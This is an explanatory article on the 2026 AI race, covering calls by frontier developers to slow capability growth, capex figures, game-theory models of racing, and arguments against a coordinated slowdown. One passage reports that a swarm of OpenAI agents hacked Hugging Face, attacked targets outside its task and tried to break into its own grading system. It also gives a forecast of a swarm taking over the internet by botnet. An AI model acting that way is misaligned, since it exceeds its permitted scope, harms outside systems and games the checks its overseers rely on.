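# Competitive pressure to keep building AI amid calls for restraint: Amazon, SpaceX and the frontier developers

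## The AI race in 2026 and what a slowdown would mean

The AI race is the competition among a small group of companies, most of them American, to build the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that AI capabilities should advance more slowly. One reason was a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems. But spending kept rising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta from July to September, a record and 84% more than a year earlier.

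Industry observers disagree about why. Some think most developers would slow down if their rivals did, but that none can risk doing it alone. Others think no coordinated slowdown is needed because each company already has good reason to move at a safe speed. Still others think any developer that wanted to slow down could simply do so. Amazon and SpaceX are useful cases because both kept building through the autumn, but neither is simply a holdout. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed the slowdown, and both companies supply computing to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it.

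### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs, makes Gemini for Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models under Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI, makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Chinese companies train capable models too, and much of the American argument about slowing down is about them.

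Most young companies can't build enough computing capacity to train and run these models, so many rent it from cloud providers. These include Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the large cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors. Nvidia earns money whichever developer is ahead, as long as someone keeps buying them. Jensen Huang was Nvidia's chief executive when he spoke against the slowdown in September. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12.

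Several companies have more than one of these roles. Google trains frontier models and rents out computing. Microsoft also rents out computing and has its own AI division, led by Mustafa Suleyman. SpaceX has the most unusual mix of businesses. It launches rockets, sells satellite internet through Starlink, and has recently become a large AI business. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, traced its AI revenue to Grok, the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX acquired, and computing leases, including reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX therefore competes with Anthropic for users while leasing computing to it. A slowdown at Anthropic could help SpaceX's AI products but hurt its leasing business.

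### What the money buys

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train AI models and to run them.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer has the model repeatedly predict missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous body of text and other data, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to reduce the errors. Pretraining a frontier model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Later stages refine the model, for instance by training it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

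Running the finished model for customers is a separate cost. Every question takes some chip time, and an agent that works for hours on a programming task takes a lot. A developer pays for pretraining once per model, but the cost of running it grows with the number of customers and how much they use it.

Much of the same hardware can be used to train a more capable model or to serve an existing one to more customers. An outsider who watches a data centre go up usually can't tell which it will do, and the owner may not have decided.

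Capital expenditure, or "capex", is money spent on lasting assets, here data centres, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. A company whose operations bring in $10 billion and which spends $12 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of minus $2 billion, and must cover the gap from savings, lenders or shareholders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft, the other big spender in that comparison, did not.

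September's calls for restraint had no obvious effect on these budgets. By Fitzgerald's tally, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026 as of July, and $720 billion to $740 billion as of October. Only Microsoft lowered its figure, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. These totals are weak evidence of the companies' intentions, though, because companies order buildings and chips long before they use them and can't easily cancel in October what they committed to in the spring.

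### Three kinds of restraint

"Slowing down AI" can mean slowing the growth of what models can do, releasing existing models later, or building fewer data centres. These are easy to confuse, and a person can consistently favour one and oppose another.

The chief executives who spoke up in September used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes Altman as saying that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A slowdown of this kind is hard to observe, because nobody can see how fast the company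 would otherwise have moved. A developer might delay a training run, or limit how much of the research on its next model it hands over to AI systems, and its progress could still look very fast from outside.

Pacing AI development is milder than stopping it. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". But asking for pacing now goes further than AI company employees did in July, when they asked for the means to slow down later if necessary. OpenAI's statement supporting the employees, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), placed the possible need for pacing "at some point in the future", and by September Amodei thought that point had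 come.

When a developer delays a release, customers can't use a model it has already trained, but its own staff can. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If each generation helps build a more capable one, the result is recursive self-improvement. A company could therefore withhold a model from the public for months, for good safety reasons, while using it to speed up work on the next. The delay would protect people from misuse of that model but might not slow the pace of progress.

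Limits on data centres come mostly from local opponents, who often worry about electricity and water. Many would object just as much if the buildings served another industry. Lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are due to take control of Congress early in 2027, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). Fewer data centres would mean less compute for both training and serving existing customers, but developers could still improve their models on the chips they had by finding better training methods. President Trump evidently saw safety and construction as separate matters. At the end of September he announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies while backing more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

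Anthropic's conduct in November shows how the three can happen separately. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's disclosure that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Such a delay slows the growth of capabilities at one company, but by itself it does not hold back a finished model or require any builder to stop work. Amodei listed pauses in model launches as a separate measure. He also announced an experimental rule about use inside the company. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before applying it to research on making later models more capable. The rule would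 still allow Anthropic to sell the model to the public on the first day.

### Why a company might keep going when it would rather not

A collective-action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone. For example, the hardware shops on a street might all open on Sundays even though every owner would like the day off. If they all closed, customers would buy their paint on Saturday instead and no shop would lose a sale. But an owner who closes alone loses Sunday's customers to the other shops, so they all open. A town rule might solve this, as might an agreement that the owners trusted one another to keep.

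Amodei treats AI development as partly a problem of this sort, so most of his proposal concerns coordination between companies and governments. The comparison holds only if a developer wants to slow down and would lose a good deal by doing so alone. A shop owner who opens on Sundays because trade is good and he enjoys the work would stay open even if his neighbours closed, but from the street his shop looks the same as those whose owners feel forced to open. Similarly, a company's rapid building of data centres doesn't show whether its rivals are forcing it to build.

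### Chronology, June to November 2026

- **June:** SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market and raised $75 billion.
- **July 28:** Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask for a pause at that time. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Of the 1,134 people on the list that day, 267 signed anonymously, according to the copy that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, made. A day later the total was above 1,200, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
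- **September 12:** Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. By Berkowitz's account, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026.
- **Late on September 12:** David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, without waiting for the government.
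- **By September 16:** Zuckerberg said that each company should ensure the safety of its own models, and Huang said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.
- **September 29:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact whose terms include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the signatories that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, listed.
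- **October 20:** SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a public company. Its quarterly AI revenue had nearly tripled, to $7.6 billion, and exceeded Starlink's.
- **October 30:** With third-quarter reports out from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, the five companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 stood at up to $828 billion. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value that day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed partly to the spending.
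- **November 12:** Huang resigned from Nvidia. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.
- **November 19:** Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- **November 30:** Amodei published his second essay, in which he disclosed the training delay and outlined principles for federal legislation on frontier AI.

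## The view that developers should slow down, but only together

Amodei came to this view recently. Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 he already thought AI could threaten human existence. But he considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would keep developing AI if democracies slowed down. By September he was asking for a slowdown. His essay that month, still the most detailed case for a joint slowdown, also explains why he hadn't wanted one earlier.

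Amodei writes that if developers had paused AI in 2023, as some people proposed, they would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

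Two developments convinced Amodei that developers should slow down now. One is recursive self-improvement, which he believes has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The urgency of his case depends heavily on that forecast, because someone who expected such a swarm in five years could accept the rest of his argument and still prefer to wait.

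His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
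3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

At step two, Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A developer that slowed down alone would put both at risk. He seems to think a company can exercise a little restraint by itself, as Anthropic did with its training delay in November, but that a slowdown long enough to matter requires its rivals to slow down too.

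By November Amodei was asking for laws as well. In his second essay he proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the general pace of frontier development. A law would also bind developers that don't want to join an agreement, such as Meta.

### Who supports a joint slowdown

Huamani quotes Altman as saying that monitoring and safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough) "have significant costs", but that pacing would be well worth them. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own policy proposals, in which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, supported international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop". The company was also willing to work with other developers even without the government's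 help.

Hassabis had proposed a standards body earlier in the year, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. The body would develop tests in areas that matter to national security, and he thought AI companies would probably have to fund it. The proposal is compatible with Amodei's plan, but testing models doesn't necessarily slow developers down. Hassabis and Amodei may agree on the direction but disagree about how much to slow down.

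The July staff letter was more cautious than any of this, since it called only for the means to slow down later. According to Stan, it referred specifically to "automated AI development", which suggests that the signatories were worried mainly about AI systems taking over AI research. The signatories included the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. It is good evidence that many technical staff, and not only chief executives, want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show that they would want their own employer to go first, since nobody asked them about that.

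A pact between the companies to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to offer customers less, which competition law generally forbids between rivals. Amodei thought certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the day after that Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

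### A ban or pause by law

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to go much further. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on September 3 that he objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". That was nine days before Amodei's essay. On September 23 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill, whose terms Cappelletti (2026) described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It has three main parts:

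- A permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- A temporary pause in developing the most advanced AI, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.
- A requirement for federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system.

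Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

The main advantage of such a law over a voluntary agreement is that a developer wouldn't need to trust its American rivals, because the government would stop them too. But the definition would be hard to apply. AI is already passing human ability in one field after another, so much would depend on which abilities the new department counted. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though that assessment came before the November elections.

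Several employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill, going much further than their employers. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Amodei is more optimistic and believes that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, doubts that such care is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he calls the standard that Anthropic is setting for others "still woefully inadequate", and argues that by trying to lead the field it pushes other companies to race. Those who want pacing and those who want a ban agree that competition makes restraint harder, but disagree, mostly, about how dangerous a careful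 developer's AI would be.

### A worked example with two companies

Suppose that two companies share a market worth 100, and that each must decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers here are purely illustrative. If both slow down, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If one races it is 15%, and if both race it is 20%. The companies split the market equally if they make the same choice, but a lone racer takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. Each company's payoff is:

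payoff = (1 − p) × share − p × L

p is the chance of catastrophe, and L is the company's own loss if one happens, on the same scale as the market. If L = 100, a company that races alone can expect 0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 100 = 53.

| Company's own loss (L) | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 53 | 2 | 20 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 23 | −28 | −20 |
| 500 | 22.5 | −7 | −58 | −60 |

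A company should compare "both slow" with "race alone" if it expects its rival to slow down, and "slow alone" with "both race" if it expects its rival to race.

At L = 100, racing has a higher payoff than slowing down, by 10.5 if the rival slows and by 18 if it races. So both companies race and get 20 each, although they could have had 42.5 each by both slowing down. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down achieves nothing, because each company gains by breaking it. An outside authority has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 18 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did, and this is the best argument for legislation with real sanctions.

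At L = 300 a company does better by matching its rival. If the rival slows, slowing yields 32.5 and racing 23; if the rival races, racing yields −20 and slowing −28. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies would like to slow down, and neither has a reason to cheat if each is confident that the other will slow too. At L = 300 slowing is the better choice if a company thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to slow. That threshold rises to 96% at L = 210 and falls to 13% at L = 400. Penalties matter less in this case than proof of what the other company is doing, which embedded evaluators are supposed to supply.

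At L = 500, slowing down is a company's best choice whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need an agreement first. If it races anyway, it has probably misjudged the danger, and the useful policy is to give it better information about the risks. But it still has a lot to gain from coordination. If its rival races, slowing down gives it a payoff of −58, only slightly better than the −60 it would get by racing too. If both slow down, its payoff is 22.5.

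The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at L = 205, and slowing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does at L = 460. These thresholds are far apart because slowing reduces the risk less when the rival is racing. If the rival has slowed, a company that slows too cuts the risk by 10 percentage points and gives up 20.5 in expected market share. If the rival is racing, the company cuts the risk by only 5 points and gives up 23.

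Real companies may well have different values of L, which would put them on different rows of the table. If one has an L of 500 and the other an L of 100, the more worried company slows and gets a payoff of −58, while the other races and gets 53. The worried company then has a strong reason to ask for a law that binds its rival.

It's hard to say which row describes the actual developers. A company can't lose more money than it has, so a board that thought only about money would probably have an L well below 205, which is more than twice the value of the whole market. A higher L makes sense if the people in charge also care about their own lives and everyone else's. September's endorsements don't settle the matter, because a chief executive could sincerely say "we should all slow down" in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, he gains when rivals slow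 down whether or not he does.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates the current companies' rivalry, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

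A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be riskier if it won, so it also loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity make disaster more likely,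 while a larger μ makes it less likely, because cutting safety then matters less compared with ability.

The authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, which means that dropping all precautions is worth half the full range of ability, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
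|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The effects of the number of teams and the enmity between them are what most people would expect, but the effect of information surprised the researchers. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose a middling level of safety, while one that knows it is weak will cut corners to catch up. When all abilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes very little care.

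But extra teams can reduce the danger when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's abilities than only their own when both ability and enmity are low. Complete ignorance is always safest, but nobody can arrange that in practice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, and they note that secrecy may undermine the trust such agreements need.

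This supports the case for slowing down together, since each team's neglect of safety is a sensible response to the others. But the model is extreme, because in it the first AI decides everything and a team that loses the race gets no second chance.

### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, thought that AI companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, rather than race towards a final prize. Such competition can still push companies to neglect safety, provided that being first brings a real advantage. Askell and her colleagues admitted that it may not, because companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

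Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a company more likely to cooperate, meaning here that it invests properly in safety. All five correspond to parts of the worked example above:

- It is more confident that its rivals will cooperate.
- It expects more from mutual cooperation ("both slow").
- It loses less if it cooperates and its rivals don't ("slow alone").
- It gains less by exploiting rivals who do cooperate ("race alone").
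- It expects a worse result if nobody cooperates ("both race").

A small change in the assumed market split can change the game. Suppose a lone racer took only 70 of the market, not 80, perhaps because some customers preferred the more careful company. At L = 300, a company that slowed alone would then get −19.5, slightly better than the −20 it would get if both raced. Slowing down would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so this would no longer be an assurance game.

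Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers' choices make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI yet. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They recommend correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

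They also point out that some collective-action problems are good for the public. Shops in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers would be worse off, and antitrust law exists partly to keep such competition going. The consumers who sued over the slowdown see the AI race this way. An agreement to slow down is collusion if faster development simply means better products, but it is more like an agreement among factories to stop polluting a river if that speed puts outsiders in danger.

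### Later models

In both the worked example and *Racing to the Precipice*, each player chooses once and can't respond to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes that restriction. Two firms can switch at any moment to any speed between a complete stop and full speed, and each can see how capable the other has become. Safety research advances at a constant rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

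What happens depends on the level of disaster risk that racing would bring:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting joint pacing from an even start isn't an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but all-out racing isn't.

In the middle range, the firms play an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the risk is 0.9. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had raced all along. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would prefer that both pace themselves.

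In the low-risk range, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to coordinate, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma at L = 100. The public may still prefer pacing, because the firms count only their own lost profits. When both firms would earn more by pacing, they can usually sustain it, since each knows that the other would respond to cheating by racing. Voluntary coordination is therefore more promising than the one-shot example suggests, provided that cheating is discovered quickly.

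That condition reverses the 2013 finding about information. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams cannot respond to one another, so knowledge can only give them a reason to cut corners. Frontier developers make decisions over months and years and constantly react to one another, so the newer result seems the better guide for them, and it favours openness about unreleased models.

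Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers who race finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the slower pace that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Requiring each developer to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%. If just one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

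Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative, so the model doesn't show that racing developers would move that fast. He attributes most of the race to the prize for arriving first, but he assigns to the prize whatever speed his other two causes can't explain. Those causes are impatience and the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. The comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule is probably more informative than the exact numbers.

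Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because none of them could then get ahead. In practice, developers publish later and less consistently, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### What the models leave out

Safety slows developers down in all of these models and rarely brings in business. Amodei thinks this is only partly true. When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If customers and engineers reward careful developers often enough, a developer that slows down alone loses less than it does in the models.

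Amodei's argument about 2023 points to another gap in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If researchers can learn about dangerous behaviour only from AI models that are capable of it, slowing capabilities too early also slows safety research. A pause would then help more at some times than at others, and a model with a constant rate of safety progress can't be used to identify those times.

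The developers also disagree about the size of the risk. In the worked example, both companies know that racing together brings a 20% chance of catastrophe. Real chief executives have only rough guesses, and one who thinks the figure is 2% will race even if he cares deeply about the outcome. Better evidence about risk might then restrain him more than an agreement would. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also simplifies the race. It studied risks that each player bears privately, not a disaster that everyone shares, and it left out regulation and concern for reputation.

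Each company in these models is also a single decision-maker, usually one that wants only profit. Askell and colleagues assumed a pure profit motive to study a pessimistic case, and warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. In actual companies, founders, safety researchers and shareholders want different things, as the staff letter showed. None of these models includes a company like Amazon or SpaceX, which has its own reasons to keep building and sells computing to a developer that wants to slow down.

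## The view that no coordinated slowdown is needed

Three days after Amodei published his September essay, Zuckerberg replied that developers didn't need to agree on a pace. He accepted that AI models could do harm, but thought each company already had enough reason to prevent it. In terms of the worked example, he believes taking proper care is a company's best choice whatever its rivals do.

One of Mark Zuckerberg's reasons is that customers won't want agents that "are misaligned with them", as he wrote in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The other is the "significant liability" that a company faces if its models cause harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also expects developers that neglect alignment to fall behind (Kanchwala, *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly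 Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*), in which case competition would make models safer.

His example is Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September after holding it back for several months to improve its safety and security. Meta hadn't asked anyone else to wait. This is decent evidence that a company can hold back a product when it sees a problem, but a developer can delay a release while training its next model at full speed.

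Zuckerberg also said that Meta was committing most of its compute to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. That commitment would affect how fast capabilities advance, but outsiders would find it hard to check. The remaining compute could also be large. Yank-Jacobs (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute.

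Huang rejected both new laws and a joint slowdown. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should "run as fast as you can", but reports that he also wanted them to pause whenever a product is not under control. He thought that a developer unable to control its systems at all should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026). He leaves each company to decide when either step is needed.

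That decision depends on how much danger the company's leaders see. Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). An executive who believes that may pause to fix an unreliable product, but won't pause to prevent a catastrophe. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed both Huang and Amodei on stage and took a position between them. He thought developers could set their own pace but should have to answer for the results (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

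### The cost of waiting

If AI is going to cure diseases, people will die of those diseases while developers wait. In his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that Biohub, the research organisation he started with his wife, already publishes biological models that help scientists design drugs. Biohub's original goal was to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects that to happen much sooner. He also predicts much faster economic growth and, over time, more jobs.

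A rough calculation shows how much this argument depends on the size of the risk. If a more capable generation of AI would save a million lives a year, a slowdown that delayed it by six months would lead to 500,000 more deaths. The slowdown would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 16,000. Amodei thinks the reduction could be far larger. Huang puts the risk at zero, in which case the slowdown would lead to 500,000 deaths without preventing any.

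Amodei also replies that companies have barely begun to use the models they already have. At the Salesforce event, he said that even if AI development froze, companies would be using only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. Pacing wouldn't take existing models away from hospitals or drug companies. This weakens the argument that a slowdown would sacrifice benefits, but some discoveries may still need models that nobody has trained yet.

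It is less clear whether a slowdown would hurt cyber defence. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses and governments. He thinks attacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are getting better. Delaying a more capable model could deprive defenders of a tool for finding holes in their software, but it would also keep that tool from attackers. A delay therefore hurts defenders mainly if they would otherwise have had the model first. Developers could give defenders early access with or without a slowdown.

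President Trump had a separate objection, that the United States must keep its lead over China.

### Who would set the pace

Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but doesn't want the largest developers to write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he published the day after Amodei's essay, he called the proposed pact "a cartel by any other name".

He compares it to the credit rating industry. By his account, American regulators designated three firms as official rating organisations in 1975 and never published criteria that would let others qualify. The companies whose bonds they rated paid them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. His other example is carmakers in Europe, who lobbied in 1985 for an exemption from competition rules, arguing that cars were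 so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

The comparison with rating firms is a good warning about embedded evaluators, who could become as few and as dependent on the companies they inspect. It is a weaker argument against coordination in general, because a government could publish its criteria and let any competent evaluator qualify. Zuckerberg, too, wants more evaluators and a wider variety of them.

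Whether a pact would hurt smaller companies depends on its terms. If a safety standard cost each developer $500 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with $1 billion would spend half. Such standards protect the leaders, but a limit on how fast the most capable models may improve would hold back only the companies at the front, and their smaller rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei's plan includes both common standards and limits on speed, so Cohere might gain from one part and lose from another.

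Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shares the worry about concentration but not Zuckerberg's view of the pace. Huamani reported that he liked the idea of embedded evaluators but insisted that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should include many countries and fields, including academia. In June, before any of the September proposals, he said in an interview that the public wouldn't accept a future in which a few companies controlled AI and took its benefits, according to IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026). Microsoft was then deciding whether to host the cheap models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and a company that rents out computing benefits when there are many developers to choose from. Nadella's objection is about who decides, so a slowdown under a broader body might satisfy him.

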